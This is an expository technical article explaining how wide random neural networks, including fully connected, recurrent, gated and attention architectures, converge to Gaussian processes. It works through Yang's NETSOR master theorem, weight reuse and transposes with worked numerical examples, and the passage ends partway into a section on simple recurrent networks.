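# Gaussian-process limits of recurrent networks, gated units and attention at infinite width

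## Wide random networks and Gaussian processes: the fully connected case

A neural network's weights and biases determine which function it computes. They are usually drawn at random before training, so an untrained network is a random function. For many architectures, this random function approaches a Gaussian process as the layers grow wider. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of those values has a Gaussian distribution. Its mean and its covariance function, or kernel, determine it completely. The mean is zero for the networks discussed here, and the kernel gives the covariance of the outputs at any two inputs.

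Statisticians took up the correspondence first. In Bayesian terms, a distribution over a network's weights defines a prior over functions, and a Gaussian process prior allows exact inference by matrix algebra, without a network. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) spent 44 hours on ten processor cores sampling from the posterior of a small network fitted to 100 data points, while the matching Gaussian process took seconds.

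Researchers have since extended the correspondence to recurrent networks, which read a sequence by applying the same weights at every step, and to attention, the operation at the core of transformers. The fully connected network comes first because its proof is short and the steps that fail for these other architectures are easy to spot.

### The network and its random weights

Take an input x made of m numbers and a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The width n goes to infinity; m, L and the number of inputs stay fixed. The network computes

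h¹(x) = W¹x + b¹

hˡ(x) = Wˡφ(hˡ⁻¹(x)) + bˡ, for l = 2, …, L.

Here φ is the nonlinearity, a fixed function such as tanh that acts on each coordinate separately. The vector hˡ(x) is the preactivation of layer l, and φ(hˡ(x)) is the hidden vector that the layer passes on. A final random linear layer v, the readout, turns the last hidden vector into an output:

f(x) = v·φ(hᴸ(x))/√n.

At initialisation, all weights and biases are drawn independently from Gaussians with mean zero. The entries of W¹ have variance σ_w²/m, those of the later matrices σ_w²/n, the biases σ_b² and the readout weights σ_v². Each coordinate of Wˡφ(hˡ⁻¹(x)) is a sum of n terms, so its variance would grow in proportion to n if the weight variance were not divided by n.

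The convergence to a Gaussian process is finite-dimensional, which means that for any finite set of inputs x₁, …, x_k, the random vector (f(x₁), …, f(x_k)) converges in distribution to a Gaussian vector. This is enough to answer questions about finitely many predictions, but questions about the whole function, such as whether it is continuous or how large it gets, need stronger forms of convergence.

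### The proof, one layer at a time

The proof below follows the outline in *Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019). It is written for two inputs, x and x′, but the same argument applies to any finite number.

The first layer needs no limit. Coordinate α of h¹(x) is row α of W¹ times x, plus a bias. That is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so the pair formed by coordinate α at x and at x′ is exactly Gaussian, with covariance

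Σ¹(x,x′) = σ_w²(x·x′)/m + σ_b².

Different coordinates use different rows of W¹ and are therefore independent. Now apply φ and form the empirical kernel, the inner product of the two hidden vectors divided by n:

Q¹(x,x′) = φ(h¹(x))·φ(h¹(x′))/n.

This is an average of n independent copies of φ(z)φ(z′), where (z,z′) is Gaussian with covariance Σ¹. By the law of large numbers, it converges to E[φ(z)φ(z′)] as n → ∞. At finite width, Q¹ varies a little between draws of the weights, but this variation vanishes in the limit.

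For the second layer, hold the first layer's hidden vectors fixed. The matrix W² is independent of them, so each coordinate of h²(x) is again a weighted sum of independent Gaussians with fixed coefficients. Given layer 1, the coordinates of layer 2 are independent Gaussians with covariance

S²(x,x′) = σ_w²Q¹(x,x′) + σ_b².

That step is exact. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) also observe in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* that, given the empirical kernel of the layer below, each layer is exactly a Gaussian process even at finite width, because the weights are Gaussian. Layer 1 affects the distribution of layer 2 only through S², which converges to a fixed matrix Σ² because Q¹ does.

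The argument needs one more step before it can be repeated, because S² is still slightly random at finite width. The empirical kernel Q² averages n terms that are independent given layer 1, but their distribution depends on S². Write F(S) for the expectation of φ(z)φ(z′) when (z,z′) has covariance S. Given layer 1, Q² has mean F(S²) and variance at most C/n for some constant C (C = 1 if φ takes values between −1 and 1), so the difference between Q² and F(S²) vanishes as n grows. If φ is continuous and grows at most linearly, F is also continuous, and F(S²) converges to F(Σ²). Q² therefore converges to the fixed number F(Σ²), and the same argument applies to layer 3 and each later layer up to L, with all the layers growing together.

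The same steps yield the kernel. For l = 2, …, L,

Σˡ(x,x′) = σ_w² E[φ(z)φ(z′)] + σ_b², with (z,z′) Gaussian of covariance Σˡ⁻¹,

and the output has the kernel

K(x,x′) = σ_v² E[φ(z)φ(z′)], with (z,z′) Gaussian of covariance Σᴸ.

Each step depends on the layer below only through the variances at x and x′ and the covariance between them. The first line of Yang's boxed algorithm omits σ_b². The term belongs there because Yang's networks have a bias in the first layer, and Lee and colleagues include it.

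### Two layers in numbers

For some nonlinearities the expectation has a closed form. One of them is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that looks much like tanh. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived the formula, which in the present notation reads

E[erf(z)erf(z′)] = (2/π) arcsin( Σ(x,x′) / √((Σ(x,x) + ½)(Σ(x′,x′) + ½)) ).

This example uses two orthogonal inputs, x·x′ = 0, each scaled so that x·x/m = 1. The network has two hidden layers, with σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0.5 and σ_v² = 1.

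The first-layer preactivations have variance 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and covariance 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The arcsine formula turns the variance into (2/π) arcsin(1.5/2) ≈ 0.540 and the covariance into (2/π) arcsin(0.5/2) ≈ 0.161. Adding the bias variance gives a variance of 1.040 and a covariance of 0.661 for the second layer. Applying the formula again, without adding a bias, gives the output kernel, with variance (2/π) arcsin(1.040/1.540) ≈ 0.472 and covariance (2/π) arcsin(0.661/1.540) ≈ 0.282.

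| Quantity | Variance at each input | Covariance between inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preactivation, Σ¹ | 1.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Second preactivation, Σ² | 1.040 | 0.661 | 0.636 |
| Output, K | 0.472 | 0.282 | 0.598 |

So a very wide random network of this kind gives outputs at x and x′ that are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of about 0.6, although the inputs are orthogonal. The correlation comes entirely from the biases, which both inputs share. With σ_b² = 0, the covariance starts at zero, the arcsine of zero is zero, and the outputs stay uncorrelated at any depth. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case for tanh networks, where the biases dominate the weights. All inputs then drift towards the same value with depth, and the kernel becomes constant.

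### Who proved what

Radford Neal established the case of one hidden layer in a 1995 thesis, and *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) restates the argument. The output is a sum of n independent and identically distributed terms, each a readout weight times a hidden unit. The central limit theorem applies if each term has finite variance, which holds for bounded activations such as tanh and for other common ones when the input weights are Gaussian. The readout weights must shrink like 1/√n, the factor written into f above. Applying the multivariate theorem to the outputs at any finite set of inputs gives the Gaussian process.

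This argument does not require Gaussian readout weights, because the central limit theorem makes the limit Gaussian, but it does require independent hidden units. In deeper networks the units are not independent, because every unit in layer 2 depends on the same random hidden vector in layer 1. Williams remarked that Neal's argument showed that a limit exists without giving its covariance, and derived the covariance for networks with one hidden layer of erf or Gaussian-shaped units.

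Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published the recursion for deeper networks in 2009, before anyone had proved that it described them. Their version covered ReLU, the function max(0,u), and related nonlinearities. They motivated it by composing feature maps. Matthews and colleagues object that this composition makes no sense, because a feature map's output may have infinitely many dimensions and need not be a valid input to the map. Matthews and colleagues credit Tamir Hazan and Tommi Jaakkola (2015) with the correct one-step lemma, which states that if a layer's preactivations are exactly Gaussian, the next layer's converge to Gaussian as the width grows. The lemma alone does not settle the deep case, because at finite width the preactivations beyond the first layer are only approximately Gaussian, and errors in one layer might in principle distort the limit of the next.

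Lee and colleagues avoided this difficulty by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting with layer 1. Each layer then receives inputs that already form a Gaussian process, so the central limit theorem applies directly. This result is weaker than one would like because real networks have layers of comparable width. Their appendix also gives the alternative derivation used above, which conditions on the empirical kernels.

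Matthews and colleagues let all the hidden layers grow at once, at any rates, provided every width strictly increases along the sequence of networks. The weights and biases are independent Gaussians with the scaling above. The nonlinearity φ must be continuous and satisfy |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m, as ReLU, the sigmoid and nearly all others in common use do. They proved that the outputs at any countable set of inputs then converge in distribution to the Gaussian process with the recursive kernel. An earlier version of their paper covered only ReLU with particular growth rates.

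φ has to be restricted in some way. Matthews and colleagues construct a φ that turns a standard Gaussian into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, so the expectation in the recursion does not exist. But the linear bound is stricter than necessary, and Yang later replaced it with a condition that allows discontinuous functions and almost any growth slower than exp(u²).

### The test: does the covariance become deterministic?

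The last step of the proof works for any architecture that ends in a Gaussian readout independent of everything else in the network.

Let a network of any kind produce hidden vectors y₁, …, y_k, each of dimension n, and let the outputs be v·y₁/√n, …, v·y_k/√n. Hold the hidden vectors fixed. The outputs are then weighted sums of the independent Gaussians in v, and so they are exactly Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariance matrix C_n has entries σ_v²(y_i·y_j)/n, which is σ_v² times the empirical kernel. Averaging over the hidden vectors gives, for any fixed vector t of k numbers,

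E[exp(i t·f)] = E[exp(−½ tᵀC_n t)],

where f is the vector of outputs. The left side is the characteristic function of f, and it determines the distribution of f.

If C_n converges in probability to a fixed matrix C, the right side tends to exp(−½ tᵀCt), the characteristic function of a Gaussian with covariance C, so the outputs are Gaussian in the limit. Yang's results use this direction.

Conversely, if the outputs converge to a Gaussian with covariance C, then the conditional covariance C_n converges to the deterministic matrix C. For any t and any s ≥ 0, the characteristic function of the outputs at √s·t is E[exp(−½ s tᵀC_n t)], which converges to exp(−½ s tᵀCt). As a function of s, this expectation is the Laplace transform of the non-negative random variable ½ tᵀC_n t, and its limit is the Laplace transform of the constant ½ tᵀCt. So tᵀC_n t converges to tᵀCt, and since this holds for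 every t, C_n converges to C.

If C_n instead approaches a matrix that is still random, the outputs converge to a Gaussian mixture, which is Gaussian conditional on that matrix but not overall. In an early example from Williams, the readout variance σ_v² is also random, drawn once for the whole network from an inverse gamma distribution. C_n then keeps the random factor σ_v² at any width, and the limiting distribution of the outputs is a multivariate t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. As a simpler example, if the conditional variance of a single output is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the output has variance 1 but a fourth moment of 3.75, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

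If a network has two independent readouts, its outputs f₁ and f₂ at one input are uncorrelated at every width. However, the covariance of f₁² and f₂² equals the variance of their shared conditional variance given the hidden units, so the outputs become independent only when that conditional variance converges to a constant. It does in the fully connected case, which is why, as Lee and colleagues note, the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent although they all use the same hidden units.

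The test requires only that averages of products over the n hidden coordinates converge to fixed numbers, so the coordinates themselves need not be Gaussian. With φ = erf, for example, they lie between −1 and 1 and cannot be Gaussian. With φ(u) = sign(u), every hidden coordinate is ±1, so the empirical kernel of an input with itself is 1 and the output at that input is exactly Gaussian at any width. Joint Gaussianity at two inputs still requires the infinite-width limit, because the two hidden vectors agree in a random fraction of their coordinates.

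### When the output has variable length

The definition of a Gaussian process above covers only functions with a fixed number of outputs per input. A recurrent network that emits a number after each word has as many outputs as the sentence has words, so Yang extends the definition. If input x gives l(x) outputs, the random function is a Gaussian process when, for any finite set of inputs, all the outputs together form one Gaussian vector, whose length is the sum of l(x) over those inputs.

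Yang's example uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which has nine words, and the same sentence without "quick" and "lazy", which has seven. A recurrent network updates a hidden state after each word and applies the same readout to every state, so it produces 9 + 7 = 16 numbers. If the network is a Gaussian process, all 16 are jointly Gaussian over the random draw of the weights. The kernel is a 16 × 16 matrix containing the variance of each output and the covariance between every pair, such as the output after the third word of the shorter sentence and the output after the eighth word of the longer one.

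The same test applies to the recurrent network. With 16 hidden states and one fresh readout, the outputs are Gaussian in the limit exactly when the 136 distinct entries of the empirical kernel (16 squared norms and 120 inner products) converge to fixed numbers. The layer-by-layer proof cannot show this convergence because it requires a new matrix Wˡ at each layer, independent of everything computed before. A recurrent network multiplies by the same matrix after every word, and once the earlier states are fixed, the entries of that matrix are no longer independent Gaussians.

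## Reused weights and the general convergence theorem

Convolutional networks pose the same problem as recurrent ones, because they reuse the same few matrices at every position of an image. Gaussian conditioning repairs the layer-by-layer proof for both. It finds the conditional distribution of a Gaussian matrix given its products with some vectors.

### One matrix, two multiplications

Let W be an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance σ²/n, and let h be a vector independent of W. Suppose we compute g = Wh, build a new vector from g, such as h′ = φ(g), and multiply by W again to get g′ = Wh′. From here on, g stands for a preactivation and h for a hidden vector.

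The layer-by-layer argument fails here because h′ depends on W, so we cannot hold h′ fixed and still treat W as a matrix of independent Gaussians. Given h and g, each row w_α of W must satisfy w_α·h = g_α, so its entries no longer have mean zero and are no longer independent of each other.

But one fact per row is not much. A row has n entries, and the constraint fixes only its component along h. A vector of independent Gaussians with equal variances has independent components in orthogonal directions, so the other n − 1 directions keep their old distribution. Given h and g, the matrix W therefore has the same distribution as

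g hᵀ/|h|² + W̃P,

where W̃ is a new, independent copy of W and P is the projection that removes the component along h. Applied to h, the first term returns g and the second returns zero, as it should. Applied to h′, the formula gives

g′ = a g + W̃Ph′, with a = (h·h′)/|h|².

This holds exactly, at any width. The vector h′ depends on g, but W̃ does not, so the coordinates of W̃Ph′ are independent Gaussians given everything earlier. Their variance is

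s² = σ² [ h′·h′/n − (h·h′/n)² / (h·h/n) ].

Suppose that the coordinates of h behave like independent draws from one distribution with finite variance. Given h, the coordinates of g are independent Gaussians, so the law of large numbers applies to the three averages h·h/n, h·h′/n and h′·h′/n. Write E[h²], E[hh′] and E[h′²] for their limits. Then a converges to E[hh′]/E[h²], and s² converges to σ²(E[h′²] − E[hh′]²/E[h²]). In the limit, each coordinate of g′ is a fixed multiple of the same coordinate of g plus independent Gaussian noise, so the pair is jointly Gaussian. Since g has variance σ²E[h²],

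Cov(g, g′) = a σ²E[h²] = σ²E[hh′],

Var(g′) = a²σ²E[h²] + s² = σ²E[h′²].

In the limit, the formulas are the same as if h′ were independent of W. Reusing W still matters, because the covariance of g and g′ would be zero if the second multiplication used a fresh matrix.

For example, if σ² = 1, h is the vector of n ones and φ is ReLU, the coordinates of g are exactly standard Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian z, E[hh′] = E[max(0,z)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and E[h′²] = 0.5. So g′ is close to 0.399g plus independent noise of variance 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

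The same calculation works after any fixed number of multiplications. Put the k vectors that W has already multiplied into the columns of an n × k matrix H, and let G = WH. Given H and G, the next product Wh′ has the distribution of Ga plus fresh Gaussian noise, with

a = (HᵀH/n)⁺ (Hᵀh′/n).

Here ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when the columns are linearly independent. The entries of HᵀH/n and Hᵀh′/n are averages over n coordinates, so one expects a to converge, but the pseudoinverse is not continuous. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ε has an inverse with entries 1 and 1/ε, which diverges as ε → 0, whereas the pseudoinverse of the limiting matrix has entries 1 and 0. The coefficients can therefore fail to converge to the expected limit if the columns of H are linearly independent at every finite width but become dependent in the limit. A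 general proof has to handle this case.

The technique came from statistical physics. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, credits Erwin Bolthausen, who used it to analyse the TAP equations for spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari used it in 2011 to analyse approximate message passing, an algorithm that recovers an unknown vector from noisy linear measurements. This algorithm applies the same random measurement matrix in every round, so it presents the same difficulty as a recurrent network.

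### A language for networks

Instead of redoing this calculation for every architecture, Yang defined a small formal language, NETSOR, and proved one theorem about every program in it.

A NETSOR program is a finite list of assignments without loops. Its variables have three types. A-vars are random Gaussian matrices. G-vars are vectors that become Gaussian as the width grows, such as preactivations. H-vars are coordinatewise functions of G-vars, such as hidden vectors, and every G-var also counts as an H-var. The program starts from some input matrices and input G-vars, and it creates new variables by three rules:

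- MatMul multiplies a matrix by an H-var and produces a G-var.
- LinComb adds G-vars with fixed coefficients and produces a G-var.
- Nonlin applies a fixed function of several arguments to G-vars, one coordinate at a time, and produces an H-var.

Each output is a number v·y/√n, where y is an H-var and v is an input G-var that appears nowhere else in the program. The vector v corresponds to the independent readout weights in the fully connected case.

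The program starts from the product W¹x, whose coordinates are Gaussian. The network's input x is not a variable in the program, because its dimension stays fixed while n grows. One program describes the computation on a whole finite set of inputs. For a recurrent network that processes two sentences, the program is a single list of assignments in which the same matrix W appears after every word of both sentences.

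Most networks are easy to write with these instructions. A convolution uses one matrix for each position in its kernel, applies each at every pixel, and sums the results with LinComb. Batch normalisation standardises each neuron across a batch of B inputs, so it is a Nonlin with B arguments. The gates of a GRU or an LSTM multiply vectors coordinate by coordinate, which is also a Nonlin.

### Means and covariances, line by line

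In the simplest version of the theorem, all vectors have the same dimension n. Each matrix W has independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance σ_W²/n. At each coordinate α, the values of all the input G-vars are drawn together from a joint Gaussian, independently across α. The means may be nonzero and the covariance may be singular, so a constant vector can be an input.

Yang then assigns a mean μ(g) to every G-var and a covariance Σ(g,g′) to every pair, working down the program. For inputs, the sampling distribution supplies both. For a linear combination, they follow by linearity. For a product g = Wh the mean is zero, and the covariance of two products with the same matrix is

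Σ(Wh, Wh′) = σ_W² E[φ(Z)φ̄(Z)],

where φ and φ̄ are the functions that produce h and h′ from G-vars, and Z is a Gaussian vector with one entry for each G-var. This is the formula σ²E[hh′] from the calculation above. The covariance is zero in all remaining cases, such as products with two different matrices, or a product and an input. The expectation involves only G-vars from earlier lines, so the recursion is not circular.

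The following program continues the ReLU example. It starts from the vector of ones, written 1, and adds the two products. All variances are 1 at initialisation, including the readout variance.

| Line | Rule | Variance with W reused | Variance with a fresh second matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ = W1 | MatMul | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| h = ReLU(g₁) | Nonlin | – | – |
| g₂ = Wh | MatMul | 0.500 | 0.500 |
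| g₃ = g₁ + g₂ | LinComb | 2.298 | 1.500 |
| v·ReLU(g₃)/√n | Output | 1.149 | 0.750 |

The two networks have the same variances until they add g₁ and g₂. The variance of the sum includes twice the covariance of g₁ and g₂, which is 0.399 with the reused matrix and zero with the fresh one. The sum therefore has variance 1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.399 = 2.298 with the reused matrix and 1.5 with the fresh one. The ReLU halves the second moment of a centred Gaussian, so the output variances are 1.149 and 0.75.

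### The master theorem

Yang's master theorem (Theorem 5.4) concerns a fixed program that satisfies the sampling assumptions and whose nonlinearities are all controlled. Let g¹, …, g^M be all its G-vars. Then for every controlled function ψ of M arguments,

(1/n) Σ_α ψ(g¹_α, …, g^M_α) → E[ψ(Z)] as n → ∞,

almost surely, where Z is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. In other words, if one reads off the values of all the G-vars at a single coordinate, the n readings behave like independent draws from one Gaussian, at least for the purpose of taking averages.

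A function φ is controlled if |φ(x)| ≤ exp(C|x|^(2−ε) + c) for some positive constants C, c and ε. The exponent has to stay below 2 because the density of a Gaussian with variance s falls off like exp(−x²/2s), so exp(x²) has an infinite mean once s reaches one half. A controlled function has a finite mean and variance under every Gaussian, whatever variances the program produces. Earlier conditions, such as the linear bound of Matthews and colleagues, were much narrower. In a 2016 paper on networks without weight sharing, Amit Daniely, Roy Frostig and Yoram Singer required φ either to be ReLU or to be bounded together with its first two derivatives, whereas controlled functions may have jumps.

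Corollary 5.5 turns the theorem into a statement about outputs. Choose ψ to be the product of the functions that produce two hidden vectors yⁱ and yʲ from the G-vars. The average is then the empirical kernel of the two vectors, and it converges to a fixed number. By the test from the fully connected case, the outputs v·yⁱ/√n converge in distribution to a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance

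K_ij = σ_v² E[φⁱ(Z)φʲ(Z)].

Corollary 5.6 applies this to architectures. For any finite set of inputs, we can write the network's computation on all of them as one program and compute K from it. If the nonlinearities are controlled, the network's finite-dimensional distributions converge to those of a Gaussian process. Yang's list of architectures includes fully connected, recurrent and convolutional networks, with skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation. Layer normalisation and attention need the extra conditions described below.

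Yang uses a linear example to explain why the word "fixed" matters. Let y = Wᴸx, where the entries of W have variance 1/n. The theorem gives y the same limiting distribution as a product of L independent matrices applied to x. Yet repeated multiplication by W should stretch x along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, exponentially fast in L. The two results are consistent because the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 only by an amount of order 1/√n, and the part of x that lies along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues shrinks as n grows. The exponential growth therefore appears only if L increases with n, whereas the theorem keeps L constant as n goes to infinity.

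The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and a quantitative version appeared only in 2026. Yang measured the rate in simulations, using 100 random networks at each width from 32 to 8,192. For a simple recurrent network, a GRU, a transformer and a network with batch normalisation, the relative distance between the empirical and limiting kernels fell like 1/√n as the width n grew.

### Why the theorem holds

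The proof is by induction over the G-vars in their order of appearance. For the inputs, the claim follows from the law of large numbers. A LinComb line needs no new argument, because a function of g₁, g₂ and g₁ + g₂ is already a function of g₁ and g₂. The hard case is a MatMul line g = Wh.

We condition on all the earlier variables. The calculation with H and G shows that the new vector g is then a linear combination of earlier products with the same W, plus noise whose coordinates are independent with variance s². The terms ψ(…, g_α) are therefore conditionally independent across α, and their average is close to its conditional mean. Integrating the noise out of ψ leaves a function of earlier G-vars only, and the conditional mean is the average of this function over α. The induction hypothesis gives the limit of this average, provided that the coefficients a and the variance s² converge.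 They do, because they consist of averages of products of earlier H-vars, to which the hypothesis also applies. The limit is the Gaussian expectation with the covariances from the recursion.

ψ may have jumps because integrating over Gaussian noise smooths it, but this smoothing needs s² to stay positive. If s² tends to zero, the limit of g is an exact linear combination of earlier G-vars, and ψ might jump on the very set where that combination holds. The discontinuous pseudoinverse causes trouble in the same situation. Yang's February 2019 version of the theorem avoided the problem with an extra assumption, "almost sure rank convergence", which requires that, for each matrix W, the vectors that W multiplies have the same rank at all large finite widths as in the limit.

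In *Tensor Programs I*, which followed in October, Yang proved what had been an assumption. The induction includes a second hypothesis, that any linear dependence in the limit already holds at large finite widths. This holds because Nonlin applies fixed functions. If a linear relation between fixed functions holds almost surely for the limiting Gaussian, it holds almost everywhere, so it also holds at finite width, where the coordinates have a continuous distribution. The noise is therefore exactly zero, rather than just small.

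Appendix F of the October paper drops the requirement of equal widths. The rules still force some vectors to share a dimension, such as the terms of a sum or two vectors multiplied by the same matrix. Yang groups these vectors into "common dimension classes" and lets the dimension differ between classes. The two hidden layers of a fully connected network form two classes. A simple recurrent network has only one, because reusing W forces the state to have the same width at every time step. The theorem holds within each class as all the dimensions go to infinity. The February version also required the ratio of any two widths to converge to a positive constant. That ratio enters the formulas once a program contains transposes, because a matrix scaled for its number of columns has the wrong scale when its transpose is applied.

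### Normalisation, attention and moving parameters

Layer normalisation takes a vector of n activations, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Each output coordinate therefore depends on all n activations, which is not allowed in Nonlin. Batch normalisation doesn't have this problem because it normalises each neuron separately, over a fixed number of inputs. Attention does, because it weights the value vectors by a softmax of attention scores, and each score is an inner product over all n coordinates of a query and a key.

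Layer normalization and attention both depend on a few scalars that converge as n grows. The mean and variance of the activations are averages over coordinates, and so is an inner product divided by n. Yang therefore extends the NETSOR language to NETSOR+, in which a nonlinearity φ(x; θ) may depend on scalars θ computed from earlier vectors. If θ converges almost surely to a constant θ°, the program should behave as if it had used φ(x; θ°) from the start. Transformers usually divide attention scores by √n instead, which can leave the scores random in the limit, and the theorem then does not apply.

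The argument needs two conditions. First, φ must be "parameter-controlled" at θ°. This means that φ(x; θ°) is controlled and that

|φ(x; θ) − φ(x; θ°)| ≤ f(θ) φ̄(x)

for some controlled function φ̄ and some f that is continuous at θ° with f(θ°) = 0. A small error in the scalars then causes a small error in the average. Yang shows that something of the kind is necessary. Let φ(x; θ) equal 1 when θx ≠ 0 and 0 otherwise, and set θ = 1/n. For a standard Gaussian vector the average of φ is 1 at every width, yet θ° = 0 and the predicted limit is 0. For layer normalisation followed by ReLU, the condition holds as long as the limiting variance is not zero. In Yang's example network, which has no biases, it is enough that the input is not the zero vector.

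The other condition, Assumption C.3 (rank stability), brings back the assumption from February. Parameters that shrink with n can create linear dependence that exists only in the limit. In Yang's counterexample, g¹ and g² are independent standard Gaussian vectors and the program computes Wg¹ and W(θg²) with θ = exp(−n). The second product is nonzero at every finite width, so the two products are linearly independent, but its limit is zero. A function that is 0 when its second argument is exactly zero and 1 otherwise therefore has average 1, while the Gaussian formula predicts 0. One can verify the assumption by checking that the limiting matrices of inner products have full rank, since any matrix close enough to a full-rank matrix also has full rank.

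The theorem for NETSOR+ assumes that θ converges, but this convergence usually comes from the theorem itself. Yang handles this with a further induction. Each scalar depends only on vectors from earlier lines of the program, so applying the theorem to those lines gives the scalar's limit, which is then used in the next line.

### Objections from the first reviewers

NeurIPS accepted the October paper, *Wide Feedforward or Recurrent Neural Networks of Any Architecture are Gaussian Processes* (2019), and published the referees' reports. Some of their criticism still helps in judging the theorem.

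One reviewer doubted that the result was new, arguing that every architecture reduces to matrix multiplications and linear combinations, which the proofs by Lee and colleagues and by Matthews and colleagues should already cover. The reduction is right, but both proofs draw a new matrix for each layer, so they do not cover reused weights. The same reviewer thought the A, G and H labels obscured the proofs, while the conditioning argument was clear without them. This is fair for any single network, since the two-multiplication calculation above needs no formal language. NETSOR is useful when one theorem has to cover recurrence, gates, convolution and normalisation in arbitrary combinations. The reviewer also complained that a theorem about untrained networks offers little practical guidance, and nothing in the theorem counters this objection. After discussion the reviewer moved to a weak acceptance.

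Another reviewer could not tell from the paper whether a recurrent network has the same kernel as a network that draws a fresh copy of W at every time step. Reuse can change the kernel, as in the ReLU program, where the output variances are 1.149 and 0.75 in the two cases. In a simple recurrent network, reuse changes only the covariances between different time steps. The reviewer also asked what happens on long sequences, where random recurrent networks may settle to a fixed point, oscillate or turn chaotic. A theorem about a program of fixed length cannot directly settle this. A third reviewer called the work "clean, elegant" but objected to its single experiment and its overlap with a companion submission. After seeing further experiments, this reviewer raised the score to 8.

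### A matrix and its transpose

NETSOR allows any number of multiplications by W but none by Wᵀ, so it cannot express an autoencoder with tied weights, which encodes with W and decodes with Wᵀ. The conditioning formula shows why this restriction is needed.

Start again from g = Wh, and suppose that the network next computes Wᵀψ(g) for some function ψ. Transposing the formula for W given h and g, and multiplying by ψ(g), gives

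Wᵀψ(g) = c h + PW̃ᵀψ(g), with c = (g·ψ(g))/|h|².

The last term is again Gaussian noise, with variance close to σ²E[ψ(g)²]. The coefficient c converges to E[gψ(g)]/E[h²], which is generally nonzero. In the earlier calculation the extra term was a multiple of g, which is Gaussian, so the sum stayed Gaussian. Here it is a multiple of h, a hidden vector that can have almost any distribution, so the sum need not be Gaussian.

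Take σ² = 1 and ψ(g) = g, so that the network computes WᵀWh. Then c tends to 1, and the output is approximately h plus independent Gaussian noise of variance E[h²]. Let h come from a step function, with a tenth of its coordinates equal to √10 ≈ 3.16 and the rest zero, so that E[h²] = 1. Nine tenths of the coordinates of WᵀWh are then spread around 0 with variance 1, and the remaining tenth are spread around 3.16 with the same variance, forming a second peak. Applying the NETSOR rule as if Wᵀ were independent of W would give a single Gaussian with variance 1, whereas the true second moment is 2.

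The output of such a network can still be Gaussian in the limit, since the test for Gaussian outputs does not require Gaussian coordinates. The kernel formula fails, however. In this example, a readout with σ_v² = 1 applied directly to WᵀWh has variance 2 in the limit, whereas the NETSOR rule gives 1.

Backpropagation is the most common reason to multiply by Wᵀ, because it uses the transpose of every forward weight matrix to compute gradients. Researchers had long made these calculations as if the transposes were independent of the forward matrices, a heuristic called the "gradient independence assumption". Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proves that for nonlinearities that grow no faster than a polynomial, the heuristic gives the right limits when the readout has mean zero, is independent of all other parameters and appears nowhere else in the network. The formula for c shows why.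 With a readout v, the backward pass multiplies Wᵀ by a vector whose coordinates are v_α times a function of g_α, so the limit of c contains the factor E[v_α] = 0 and the term in h vanishes.

The same paper gives a network in which the heuristic fails. It has two hidden layers with nonlinearity z², and its output is the average of the last hidden vector's coordinates, with no random readout. The first hidden vector is all ones. The gradient with respect to that vector, multiplied by n, is 2WᵀW1. If Wᵀ were independent of W, the coordinates of this scaled gradient would have mean 0 and variance 4, but Yang computes their mean directly and finds 2.

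Programs such as WᵀWh remained outside these results. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, proves a master theorem for every program with matrices, transposes and coordinatewise nonlinearities. A general treatment of transposes had already appeared in the February 2019 paper, in a form that Yang later described as dense. The new version attaches to each vector x a random variable Zˣ that describes a typical coordinate, with rules for computing it line by line. For a standard Gaussian vector v and a matrix A with entries of variance 1/n, the rules give

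Z^(AᵀAv) = Zᵛ + S,

with S a standard Gaussian independent of Zᵛ. One can see this from the entries as well. Coordinate α of AᵀAv contains v_α multiplied by the sum of the squared entries in column α of A, which tends to 1, and the many remaining cross terms add up to the noise. As a check, the average squared coordinate of AᵀAv tends to 1 + 1 = 2, which is the second moment of the Marchenko–Pastur law, the classical limit for the eigenvalues of AᵀA. Yang derives the whole law in this way.

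According to *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021), the products Wx are jointly Gaussian, with the covariance given by the NETSOR recursion, if the vectors x do not depend on any product with Wᵀ. Otherwise, the calculation must include extra terms. By including them, Yang extends the Gaussian process limit to networks that use both a matrix and its transpose in the forward pass. Tied autoencoders with an independent Gaussian readout therefore also converge to Gaussian processes.

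## Simple recurrent networks

A simple recurrent network reads a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_T, such as the embeddings of the words in a sentence, and updates a state of n neurons after each one:

h₁ = Ux₁ + b

h_t = Wφ(h_{t−1}) + Ux_t + b, for t = 2, …, T.

The output after step t is v·φ(h_t)/√n. The matrices W and U, the bias b and the readout v are the same at every step and for every sequence. At initialisation their entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n for W, σ_u²/m for U (where m is the dimension of x_t), σ_b² for b and σ_v² for v.

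The NETSOR program for this network starts from the matrix W and the Gaussian vectors Ux_t, b and v. Each step takes one LinComb line and one Nonlin line, and every step after the first also takes a MatMul line. For Yang's two example sentences, with seven and nine words, the program has 16 LinComb lines, 16 Nonlin lines and 14 MatMul lines, all of which use the same W. A word that occurs in both sentences contributes the same vector Ux twice, which the theorem permits because the covariance of the inputs may be singular.

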